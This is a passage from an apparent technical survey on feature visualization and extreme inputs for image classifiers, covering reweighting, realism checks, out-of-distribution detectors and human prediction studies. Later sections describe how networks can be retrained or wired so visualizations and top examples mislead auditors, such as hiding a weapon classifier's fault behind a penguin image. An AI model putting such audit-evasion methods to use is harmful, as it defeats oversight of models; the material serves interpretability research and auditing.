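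Only about 2% of the members of B lie beyond 3. No distribution with an average logit of 5.9 is closer to the data than the reweighted one, yet half of its samples are more extreme than almost every member of the class. No other value of $\beta$ reproduces the class either. Matching B's average logit of 2 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.26, which gives a mixture with 74% in a bell centred at 1.5 and 26% in a bell centred at −0.5.

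Multiplying the data distribution by the class probability instead gives

$$p(x)\,p(B\mid x)=p(B)\,p(x\mid B)$$

by Bayes' rule. After normalization, this is class B itself, centred at 1. Nguyen and colleagues preferred the log-probability to the logit for this reason. It is also safer to overweight. With $\beta=10$, the logit moves the main bell to 21, whereas raising the class probability to the tenth power only moves the peak to 1.65. A search on the class probability stalls near certainty, which is an advantage here.

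The class probability, with a weight close to 1, is the better choice for seeing which images the classifier assigns to the class. The logit is better for finding what still raises the score once the class probability is near 1. With the logit, it makes sense to start with a small $\beta$, raise it in steps, and report the average score at each step next to the scores of real images. In the example, the highest score among a thousand members of B is typically 8.4, so pictures that average well above that are exaggerations, even if they look natural.

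The class probability also has a weakness as an objective, because mistakes that are rare under the prior stay rare in the resulting pictures. Suppose a classifier is certain that both freight cars and bare walls with graffiti are freight cars, and that such walls are a hundred times less common than freight cars under the prior. Then only about one picture in a hundred will show a wall. An objective that rewards disagreement between classifiers targets such mistakes directly.

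The number of classes matters a lot at the low end. In the two-class example, multiplying the data density by $1-p(B\mid x)$ gives class A, while using the negative logit with $\beta=1$ puts 98% of the probability in a bell centred at −3. With a thousand equally common classes, multiplying by one minus the probability of "lion" keeps 99.9% of the data, so the samples are ordinary photographs of everything else. The lion logit can still distinguish between these photographs, so it is more informative here.

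### Why a threshold gives a different picture

One could instead keep only the images whose scores exceed a threshold, which is roughly what looking at the top of a ranking does. Zhou and colleagues identify two problems with this. The first is boundary bias, where most images that pass a high threshold only just pass it. In the example with two bell curves, about one input in 1,500 has a logit above 8. These inputs average 8.6, and 83% of them are between 8 and 9. If reweighting produces the same average, only 32% of the inputs above 8 are between 8 and 9.

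The second problem is that a small change in the threshold can greatly change which inputs are selected. Raising the threshold from 8 to 8.1 removes 15% of the selected inputs, while moving the reweighted bell curve by the same amount changes only about 2% of its probability. The KL divergence between the old and new thresholded distributions is infinite because some inputs that were possible before now have zero probability, though this exaggerates the change. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on a two-dimensional artificial dataset using total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of inputs. After a small rise in the target, the thresholded distribution changed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as the reweighted one.

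In the same test, the reweighted distribution also stayed closer to the data at every target. Boundary bias was nearly the same for both approaches at the lowest target, but at the highest target it was more than twice as large with a threshold as with reweighting.

Reweighting also works on an existing dataset, by drawing photographs with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta s(x)}$. When $\beta$ is large, however, nearly all the probability goes to the few highest-scoring images, so the method again amounts to ranking the photographs by score and taking the top ones.

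### Results on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model to draw new images from the reweighted distribution. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished picture, computes how that estimate's score would change, and moves the unfinished picture in the direction that raises the score, by an amount proportional to $\beta$. They prove that EnergyDPS approximates the formula under certain conditions.

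They tested it on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using features from a sparse autoencoder variant. These are internal features, not class logits, so the results may not fully carry over to classifier scores. For 100 random features, they tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activate the feature most. They rated image quality automatically with QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people and two AI models, who did not know which method had made which pictures, also rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept.

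| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

The gain in clarity is large, and both AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest. The raters' descriptions of its pictures agreed slightly better with one another. Its good image quality is less surprising because it is built on a diffusion model, and on NRQM it is practically tied with DiffExplainer. The raters saw only generated pictures, so the study does not show that these explain a feature better than the top real photographs do. A clear shared concept could also come partly from the diffusion model, which generates clear concepts more readily than obscure ones.

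### Benign and malignant versions of a skin lesion

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps available to the public. The audit used both ends of each classifier's score, then checked the result without a generator. A journal published the work in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

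Each classifier had its own generator, which takes a photograph and a target score and returns an altered photograph. Training rewarded the generator when the altered photograph reached the target score, looked real to a second network trained to detect generated images, and could be converted back to the original. The generator then produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each lesion. These versions only had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold, so they show how a lesion's appearance changes as the score rises or falls, but not how it looks at the score's extremes.

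Comparing the two versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the original. If the generator slightly blurs every image, for example, both versions will be blurred, and nobody will mistake the blur for something the classifier responds to.

Two dermatologists independently examined pairs made from 100 dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument) and 92 ordinary clinical photographs. They did not know which version was which or which classifier was involved. For each pair, they said which version looked more like a melanoma and described every difference they noticed. They first wrote in their own words and could later also choose from a list based on those descriptions.

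They noticed darker pigmentation of the lesion in most pairs, more often than any other difference. It usually raised the classifier's malignancy score, and dermatologists also treat it as a sign of malignancy. The exception was ModelDerm, which gave lesions with darker pigmentation a more benign score in dermoscopic images, a type of image absent from its training data. Other differences also made medical sense, such as the number of colours in a lesion. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and how pink it was.

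Pinker skin made a classifier called DeepDerm rate images as more benign and made Scanoma, one of the apps, rate them as more malignant. To check this without a generator, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 images in the dermoscopic dataset and ran the classifiers again. The scores moved in the same directions as in the pairs. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Different lighting or camera settings could therefore affect a diagnosis.

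In the generated pairs of clinical photographs, the malignant version consistently had darker surrounding skin. The effect was most prominent for a classifier trained only on light skin. The darkening could come from skin tone, lighting or camera exposure, and the pairs cannot distinguish between these causes.

The colour test covers only one of the many differences the dermatologists listed, because most of the others are hard to change in isolation. The dermatologists could also report only what they could see and describe. Agreement with them was a poor guide to a classifier's quality. Scanoma agreed best with their judgement of which version looked malignant, but some other classifiers were more accurate.

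### Whether the prior supplies the meaning

Very different pictures can get similarly high scores. Zhou and colleagues showed this by adding a second objective, how well the picture matched a fixed text according to CLIP. As they raised this match from 4 to 41, the content of the pictures changed greatly, while the DINOv3 feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Even without a second objective, the generator determines details that the score leaves open, and a viewer may wrongly attribute them to the classifier. Several controls can help separate the generator's influence from the classifier's.

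One control is to keep the prior fixed and change the classifier. Augustin and colleagues altered the same photographs towards the same target classes using four different classifiers as guides, and found the choice of classifier could strongly affect the result. The audit of skin-lesion classifiers provides better evidence. All its generators had the same design and training settings, and for each type of image they learned from the same photographs. If the generators had supplied the link between pink skin and a benign lesion, the link should have had the same direction for DeepDerm and Scanoma, but it did not.

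Agreement between classifiers is harder to interpret. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports that when a diffusion model altered images of tumour tissue to change one classifier's answer, three independent classifiers also responded in the intended direction. This makes it unlikely that the changes only fooled the first classifier. But the three would also agree if the diffusion model had simply drawn typical tissue of the target type.

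Another control replaces the classifier with one that has not learned the class, such as a copy with random weights, and keeps everything else the same. If the search for "lion" still produces a lion, the lion came from the prior or the starting point. This could happen with DiG-IN, because some of its searches start from a prompt that names the class. However, a network with random weights might have such weak gradients that the image hardly changes. A network trained on shuffled labels may be a fairer comparison, because it has learned to give confident answers unrelated to the image's content.

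A simpler version uses no classifier, as in DEXTER's comparison with the bare class name. The same check works for a single picture. In one DiG-IN example, replacing "Walker hound" with "redbone", another dog breed, in the text produced a dog that the classifier gave a 0% probability of being a redbone. The search then raised this to 99%. The pictures from before and after the search are both worth showing, because the difference between them is the classifier's contribution.

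The search can also target a class that was not among the prior's training classes. Nguyen and colleagues combined their generator, which had been trained only on ImageNet, with a classifier for 205 kinds of scene. Together they produced realistic alleys and hotel rooms, although neither is an ImageNet class. The classifier must have supplied at least the arrangement, but the walls and furniture could have come from the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced the classifier with a captioning model, the generator failed on "giraffe" and "people", which were also missing from its training classes. This failure is weak evidence about the captioning model, because the generator may have been unable to draw a giraffe, or the many words in a caption may have pulled the search in different directions.

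It would be hard to repeat this with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on an enormous range of images from the web. But it still has gaps. It did not associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel, so DiG-IN started from a picture of a person and never produced an image of the dog.

DeGrave and colleagues removed the class from their prior more subtly. In the method they started from, a network scores the realism of each generated image by comparing it with real images that received the same prediction. The generator can then score well by copying anything that tends to accompany malignant predictions, including details that don't affect the classifier's output. They compared generated images with all real images instead, so an image no longer had to look typical of either class to look realistic.

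## Checking realism and whether the network processes the image normally

When looking at an optimized picture is not enough, several checks can help test whether it is realistic or whether the classifier processes it as it would a photograph.

### Comparing the score with real scores

The easiest check is to score many real images and see where the optimized image ranks among them. If none of $n$ randomly chosen images scores as high, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in $n$ such images would. ImageNet has 50,000 validation photographs, so if the optimized image scores higher than all of them, fewer than about one such photograph in 17,000 would score as high. But each class has only 50 of those photographs, so scoring higher than every lion photograph shows only that fewer than about 6% of lion photographs would score as high.

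*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied this check to a model that predicts brain responses to video. An optimized image raised the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. According to the paper, this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison used only one portrait and one line drawing, so other photographs might score higher.

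A score within the range for real images is only weak evidence that an image is realistic. A search that starts from static and raises the score to an extreme passes through ordinary scores on the way. If someone stopped the search when the lion logit reached the average for lion photographs, the image might still be static.

### Measuring the distance from real images

Distances between distributions, such as the KL divergence and total variation, are useful for judging a set of images but not a single image. If a search always returns the same image, that image has a probability of 1 under the search and practically 0 under the data distribution, so the total variation is 1, its maximum. The same would be true of a method that always returned the same real photograph.

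They also show how far the inputs move from the data as the score rises. In the two-dimensional test by Zhou and colleagues, reweighting the data to reach average scores of 5, 6 and 7 gave total variations from the data of 0.15, 0.31 and 0.51. Keeping only inputs above a threshold gave 0.20, 0.42 and 0.62. Nobody can compute these numbers for photographs, because their true distribution is unknown.

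A common substitute is the FID, which uses the features that a network computes for the images. It summarizes each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With one feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on photographs, while half the synthetic images give exactly −1 and the other half exactly +1. The FID is then zero, although no synthetic image gives 0, the most common value among photographs.

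The results in *VITAL* show how much such measures can disagree. The table gives three measures: the share of pictures that the network under study assigned to the intended class, the FID, and the share that CLIP recognized. DeepInversion, an earlier method, raises the class logit and matches statistics of the network's features.

| Network | Method | Own network | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
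| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100.0% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 9.2% | 1.80 | 9.3% |
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 100.0% | 0.20 | 10.0% |
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 99.9% | 0.27 | 58.7% |

On DenseNet121, DeepInversion has the best FID and perfect accuracy on the network itself, but CLIP recognizes barely more of its images than of MACO's. FID values also differ greatly between the two networks, so methods can only be meaningfully compared within one network. Both DeepInversion and *VITAL* match features of real images by design, which gives them an advantage on FID because it is computed from features.

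A map of internal features for five dog breeds had the same problem. Real photographs formed five clusters. Pictures made with the 2017 method all landed at one point away from those clusters. DeepInversion's pictures landed in the correct clusters, even though it was hard to see a dog in the pictures. The map squeezes many dimensions into two, so its distances are only a rough guide. An image can therefore be close to real photographs in a classifier's features without looking like a photograph.

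### Why a familiarity detector accepts an optimized image

Out-of-distribution detectors usually give each input a familiarity score and reject inputs below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the highest class probability as this score, which tends to be larger for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones. Other detectors use the highest logit or the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits.

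These detectors fail on optimized inputs because the search raises the very number that they use. Suppose a detector accepts every image whose top logit exceeds 10, and that this rejects 99.99% of unfamiliar photographs. A search that takes the lion logit to 15 produces an image that the detector must accept. The 99.99% describes only images that nobody selected for their scores. Using the summed exponentials doesn't help, since

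$$\log\sum_k e^{z_k}\ge z_c$$

for every class $c$. Raising one logit far enough therefore raises this measure above any threshold. One could also reject scores that are too high, but this only repeats the comparison with real scores and misses a search that stops earlier.

Some real photographs cause the same failure. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of things outside the thousand ImageNet classes, which classifiers consistently assign to one of those classes with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such errors are unavoidable for detectors that look for unconfident predictions or unusual features, because neither is the same as an input coming from a different distribution. Detectors that measure distance in feature space can fail because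 the features don't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or because the best way to measure distance depends on unfamiliar inputs the designer hasn't seen.

Published accuracy figures for detectors may also be misleading. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that in some common test sets, more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar images contained an object from one of ImageNet's classes. They built a cleaner set, NINCO, and checked every image by hand. But they use "unfamiliar" to mean unrelated to the classes, so a synthetic picture of a lion could count as familiar, however improbable its pixels are.

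A detector trained directly on synthetic images avoids some of these problems. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to distinguish 1.28 million photographs from 472,500 images saved at various stages of the 2017 method, from noise to finished picture. It classified 99.5% of new images correctly, including visualizations of classes absent from its training data. Its accuracy did not drop when they switched off the random shifts, rotations and resizing in the search.

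The detector was also 99.2% accurate on visualizations of an adversarially trained network, without retraining. So although robust classifiers produce more recognizable pictures, these are still easy to tell from photographs, which supports calling them out-of-distribution. But a detector like this mainly learns the style of one method, just as AlexNet's extra class for fooling images mainly learned the style of the formulas, so images from a diffusion model could easily pass as photographs.

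### Trying the image on other classifiers

The network under study should be the first classifier to try. In the table above, ResNet50 assigned only 29% of MACO's pictures to the intended class, although the search had raised that class's logit. According to *VITAL*, the pictures seemed to contain irrelevant features that led the network to misclassify them, and another logit can rise more than the intended one. The 29% is hard to reconcile with the average of 91% that Fel and colleagues found for MACO's ResNet pictures with other classifiers, so the details of the search probably matter a great deal.

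When separately trained classifiers agree on an image, it is unlikely to exploit a peculiarity of one network. But classifiers trained on the same photographs can make the same mistake, such as taking graffiti for a freight car. CLIP provides a more independent check because it was trained on different images. It recognized 66.6% of VITAL's pictures for ResNet50, close to the 69.1% it recognized among real photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly. This shows that the pictures contain recognizable content, but they may still be unrealistic.

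Disagreement between networks is harder to interpret than agreement. If only one network has learned something, a faithful picture of it should not produce the same response in the others. Such a picture may be the most useful kind for finding that network's faults.

### A unit that responds to feathers and visualizes as a donut

A synthetic image could pass all the checks so far even if the network processes it quite differently from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues showed that this is possible with an extreme case. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, a network for ImageNet, so that a unit would respond to feathers in photographs but its visualization would show a donut.

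The circuit has six units. $F$ is the existing logit for feathers and $D$ the existing logit for donuts, with negative values set to zero. $E$ is the small detector described above, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the search. The other three are

$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F+kE-k),\qquad A=B+C$$

where $k$ is a number larger than $D$ and $F$ ever become. Take $k=100$ and a photograph of a feather with $F=20$ and $D=3$. Since $E=1$, $B$ is $\max(0,3-100)=0$ and $C$ is $20+100-100=20$, so $A$ equals $F$. For an image from the search, $E=0$. Now $B$ equals $D$, and $C$ is zero because $F-100$ is negative. A search that tries to raise $A$ therefore raises the donut logit.

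Geirhos and colleagues copied this circuit for every logit and shifted all the visualizations by 100 classes. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, and this small drop occurred because the detector occasionally misclassifies a photograph as synthetic. They could also replace $D$ with a unit that contains a fixed picture, so that visualizing a logit produced the Mona Lisa. On NINCO's unfamiliar photographs, 98.6% of the predictions stayed the same.

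A second construction needs no detector and instead relies on optimized images scoring higher than photographs. It adds a term to a unit's output that stays at exactly zero until the activation exceeds anything seen on photographs, then steers the optimization towards a different picture. In one layer of a ResNet50, this gave all 512 units nearly identical visualizations without changing accuracy. The method was slightly harder to apply to an adversarially trained network, where some photographs activated a unit more than its visualization did, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

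Nobody would build such a network by accident. The constructions prove only that a network's behaviour on photographs need not constrain what a search finds. Visualizing $D$ and $F$ would still produce the original pictures, and anyone who inspects the architecture can see the added parts.

### Comparing activity layer by layer

The circuit sends photographs and synthetic images along different paths, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in an unaltered Inception-V1. If a visualization of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, at least in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

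For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of a photograph and a visualization of its class. They then placed the last of these on a scale set by the other two:

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{different}}}$$

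A value of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A value of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. Comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the study used ten random classes with ten visualizations each, and only a sample of the possible pairs.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualization of "cat" was about as dissimilar to photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes were. It rose only in the last third, where some rise is unavoidable because the search directly increases the activation of a unit in the last layer.

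To test whether the network processes visualizations differently because they are out-of-distribution, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the photograph comparisons with a newer collection of ImageNet classes and with NINCO, whose classes the network has never learned. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class still produced much more similar activity than a visualization and a photograph of the same familiar class did. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the difference. But the detector's accuracy suggests that the visualizations may be out-of-distribution in a much stronger sense.

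Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion seems too strong for what the test measures. The correlation counts every unit in a layer equally, but only some units matter for the cat logit. A picture with the right ears and fur but an absurd background would score poorly even if the ears and fur raised the logit in the normal way. Weighting each unit by its effect on the logit would make the correlation more informative. The scale is also very sensitive in early layers, where photographs of the same class may be barely more alike than photographs of different classes. If the same-class correlation were 0.32 and the different-class correlation 0.30, a shift of 0.01 would move the result by half the scale.

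The test covered one network and one visualization method, and other methods could do better. *VITAL*'s pictures probably would, but that would be weaker evidence because the method matches real activations by design. Extreme real examples should pass easily because they are photographs. Even when a picture passes, it can mislead viewers about what a unit responds to. If every cow in the training set stood on grass, a unit that responds only to grass could have a realistic cow on grass as its visualization. The network would process that picture normally, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

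### What the two extremes can prove

Even a perfect search for a function's extremes leaves its other values uncertain. In their theorems, Geirhos and colleagues give an observer four facts about a function: an input where it is lowest, an input where it is highest, and its values at both. The observer must predict its value everywhere else. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem proves that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any function, there is another function with the same four facts for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

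This holds for neural networks, including those that minimize a training loss, and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. Another theorem shows that an observer can't even reliably tell from the four facts whether a new input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Knowing a unit's minimum and maximum outputs, and the inputs that produce them, is not enough to predict its output on other inputs. Suppose two units each take a single grey level, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first outputs 0 up to mid-grey, then rises steadily to 1 at white. The second rises steadily from 0 at black to 1 at mid-grey and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at black and a maximum of 1 at white, so an observer who knows only these facts cannot tell them apart. At mid-grey, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs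 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The two units differ by 0.5 on average over all grey levels, so the problem is not confined to mid-grey.

These worst-case results prove that a misleading twin exists for every function, but not that training tends to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks behave this way, but note that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. That is a fair point, though the observer in the theorems knows much less than a researcher normally would.

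Testing on real examples helps most. A single measurement at mid-grey distinguishes the two units. With a real classifier, someone could use a visualization to form a hypothesis and then predict the scores of 100 randomly chosen photographs. If 95 predictions are right, the hypothesis works for between 89% and 98% of such photographs, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about the network's form. The theorems do not contradict this, because they cover errors on any possible input, including static. More top-ranked photographs help less than random ones, because two functions can share the same five highest-scoring images and still behave differently close to them.

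Searching for several optima can also help. On the second unit, searches that start from various greys end at various greys between the middle and white, which reveals the flat stretch. On the first unit, each search either climbs to white or gets stuck where it started. In a large network, repeated searches can similarly reveal several kinds of image that excite one unit, but they reveal little about the middle of the unit's range.

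If we know a classifier's structure, the input that maximizes its score can sometimes reveal the classifier completely. For a linear classifier, a search that penalizes large pixel values returns a scaled copy of the weights, so anyone who knows the penalty's strength can recover every weight. If the search instead only restricts pixels to the range from black to white, the result reveals only the signs of the weights, which many other classifiers share. Deep networks are not linear, but some units may be closer to linear than others. Geirhos and colleagues found that people interpreted units somewhat better when the search direction changed little in its first steps, which is one measure of linearity, but another measure showed no such link.

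### Changing the picture by retraining

The added circuit is easy to find for anyone who looks at the architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar effect by changing only the weights. They retrained a network so that, in the region a search would probably cross, a unit's activation forms a smooth hill with a chosen picture at the top:

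$$f(x)=C-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x_{\text{target}}-x\rVert^2$$

The gradient is $\gamma(x_{\text{target}}-x)$, which points straight at the target, so each step covers a fixed share of the remaining distance. If that share is 10%, only 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second training objective keeps activations on real images unchanged. The network can satisfy both objectives because photographs lie mostly outside the region that the search crosses.

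The method reproduced the target almost perfectly in small networks but only partly in large ones. For ResNet50, Bareeva and colleagues tried to make the visualization of the "wolf spider" logit show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The result had the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the ball's green, but not the composition of the target photograph. Its CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.53 to 0.69, while the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Retraining more aggressively raised the similarity to 0.72 but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and retraining even more aggressively made both worse. Networks with more units per layer were easier to alter. Among the deepest networks tested on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost 30 points of accuracy, while the widest lost about 2 and copied the target more closely.

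In the most worrying example, a classifier built on CLIP detects weapons in images, but its training labels wrongly marked all assault rifles as harmless. Before the manipulation, the visualization of the internal "assault rifle" feature clearly showed a rifle, which could have helped someone find the fault. Afterwards, it showed a penguin. The classifier still classified every assault rifle as harmless and recognized 98% of other weapons, compared with 99% before.

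The change was detectable from real images. About 91 of the 100 test images that most activated the rifle feature were the same before and after the change, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider logit, about 72 of the 100 were the same, although a Dalmatian had moved to the top. Someone who sees a penguin in the visualization but rifles among the top photographs has good reason to be suspicious, even without the original network for comparison.

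### Changing the real top examples

A network can also be manipulated to change which real images activate it most. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to weaken the response of each channel in its last convolutional layer to the ten photographs that most activated it. Photographs with different content replaced them, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. In another version of the attack, photographs of goldfish took some or all of the top ten places for many channels. The synthetic visualizations hardly changed, and one still suggested cats when most of the channel's top photographs showed goldfish.

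The overall ranking of images changed much less than the top of the ranking. In the goldfish experiment, the old and new rankings had an average correlation of 0.65, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Sampling images from the whole range of activations would therefore probably have revealed more of a channel's old behaviour than the top ten images did.

They also used the method to hide a bias. AlexNet's recognition rate for baseball players was 77 percentage points higher in one gender group than in the other. After retraining, the top photographs for 200 units related to people looked more balanced between the groups, but the gap was still 73 points.

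In these experiments, comparing real and synthetic examples would have revealed a mismatch. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) defeated that check by changing both together, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Most channels in the altered layer ended up with the same top photographs and nearly the same synthetic image. In the last convolutional layer, the channels still ranked photographs in much the same order as before (a correlation of 0.75). In the layer before it, the correlation was −0.28, so those channels had changed what they respond to. Their new pictures may be partly accurate descriptions of the altered network, rather than false descriptions of the original.

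Tracing how earlier layers feed a channel gave some protection. At least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer stayed the same after the change. When Nanfack and colleagues kept only the 30% of parameters that mattered most to one altered channel, they largely recovered its original visualization. They then designed another form of retraining that also disguised these connections, though it worked less well on several channels at once.

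### Auditing a model that somebody else trained

An auditor who did not train the model has to consider that its developer may have anticipated the audit. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations are not reliable for such audits, and recommend using them to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them. If a visualization shows a rifle, the auditor has good reason to test the classifier on photographs of rifles, but that test is still worth running if the visualization shows a penguin instead.

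All these manipulations have to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, or customers would notice, so the auditor's strongest option is to test that behaviour directly. A few dozen photographs of assault rifles would have exposed the weapon classifier, whatever its visualizations showed. But the auditor would have had to think of testing rifles, and an unmanipulated visualization would have helped with that.

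It also helps if the developer cannot predict the audit, because the manipulations depend on knowing roughly how the search will run or which photographs the auditor will rank. An auditor can use private photographs, several search methods and unusual starting images, and can look at the whole range of scores. These measures can still fail. The detector in the six-unit circuit kept working when the search changed, and the construction without a detector kept working when the search started from a photograph. A developer who learns of a particular check can also train against it.

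Most developers have no reason to deceive anyone, and the manipulated networks provide little evidence of how often ordinary visualizations are misleading. For a model from a trusted source, the layer-by-layer results and predictions on new photographs are more relevant than the attacks.

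## Testing whether extreme inputs reveal what a model has learned

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) showed four pictures made by starting from random noise and raising a classifier's score for "dumbbell". The pictures contained dumbbells, but each also included part of a muscular weightlifter. They guessed that the network may never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and suggested that such pictures can help people correct training mistakes.

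The search had to keep the image statistically similar to natural images, for instance by correlating neighbouring pixels. That constraint contains no information about arms, so the arms very probably came from the network. It is still unclear how much they matter. Suppose two networks give the following average margins for "dumbbell" to four kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
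|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell held by an arm | 9 | 9 |
| Dumbbell alone | 6 | −1 |
| Arm alone | −2 | 1 |
| Neither | −8 | −8 |

Both networks score highest on a dumbbell with an arm, so a search for the highest-scoring input could produce the same picture for both. Network A also recognizes dumbbells on their own, and an arm just makes it more confident. Only network B has the fault that the picture suggests, because it misses dumbbells without an arm and labels an arm alone "dumbbell".

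Scoring all four kinds of photograph would show which kind of network Google had, but Mordvintsev and colleagues reported no such test. Photographs of dumbbells alone may also differ in other ways, such as showing a shop shelf instead of a gym. A cleaner test would be to edit the arm out of a photograph, fill in the background, and compare the scores before and after, with a control edit that removes something else of about the same size. Testing Mordvintsev and colleagues' guess about the cause would require a separate experiment, which is to count the arms in the training photographs, add photographs of dumbbells alone, and retrain.

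### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

If extreme inputs show what a unit responds to, someone who has studied them should be able to predict its response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. These were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 feature visualization method. Participants had to choose which of two other ImageNet photographs, one from each end of its activation range, activated the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

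Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with real photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with real photographs. Without any images at the sides, they did little better than guess. In a second experiment, participants were right 91% of the time with real photographs but only 72% of the time with synthetic images. Experts did no better than other people, and channels that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret were only slightly easier to predict.

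Real photographs have an advantage in this task because the test images are also real photographs with extreme scores. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to understand how a network handles real images. But participants can also succeed by matching pictures that look alike, without knowing what the channel detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of the task that replaces the participants with a measure of visual similarity. The automated scores correlate with human scores, so matching may explain much of the participants' success.

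Participants can also use the images from the low end as a shortcut. If these all show corn, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the right answer, whatever the channel detects. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the top images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the channel. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer. In an earlier study, the ResNet-50 had looked easier to interpret, with 83% correct against 80% for the transformer. Relative to the new baselines, however, the transformer shows the larger gain, about 27 points against 23 for the ResNet-50.

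Colin and colleagues treat this as a flaw because it inflates the scores of different networks by different amounts. It is also modest evidence that the low end is informative, because participants could use it to predict responses with almost no help from the high end. Three of Borowski's participants said that the low end was important to their decisions. But real photographs helped participants more than synthetic images even without the low end. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time with a real photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

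### Slightly less extreme photographs

In the earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), more than 1,900 participants did the task for 767 units in nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network when they saw real photographs, and less often when they saw synthetic images. Synthetic images helped more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but real photographs still helped far more for both.

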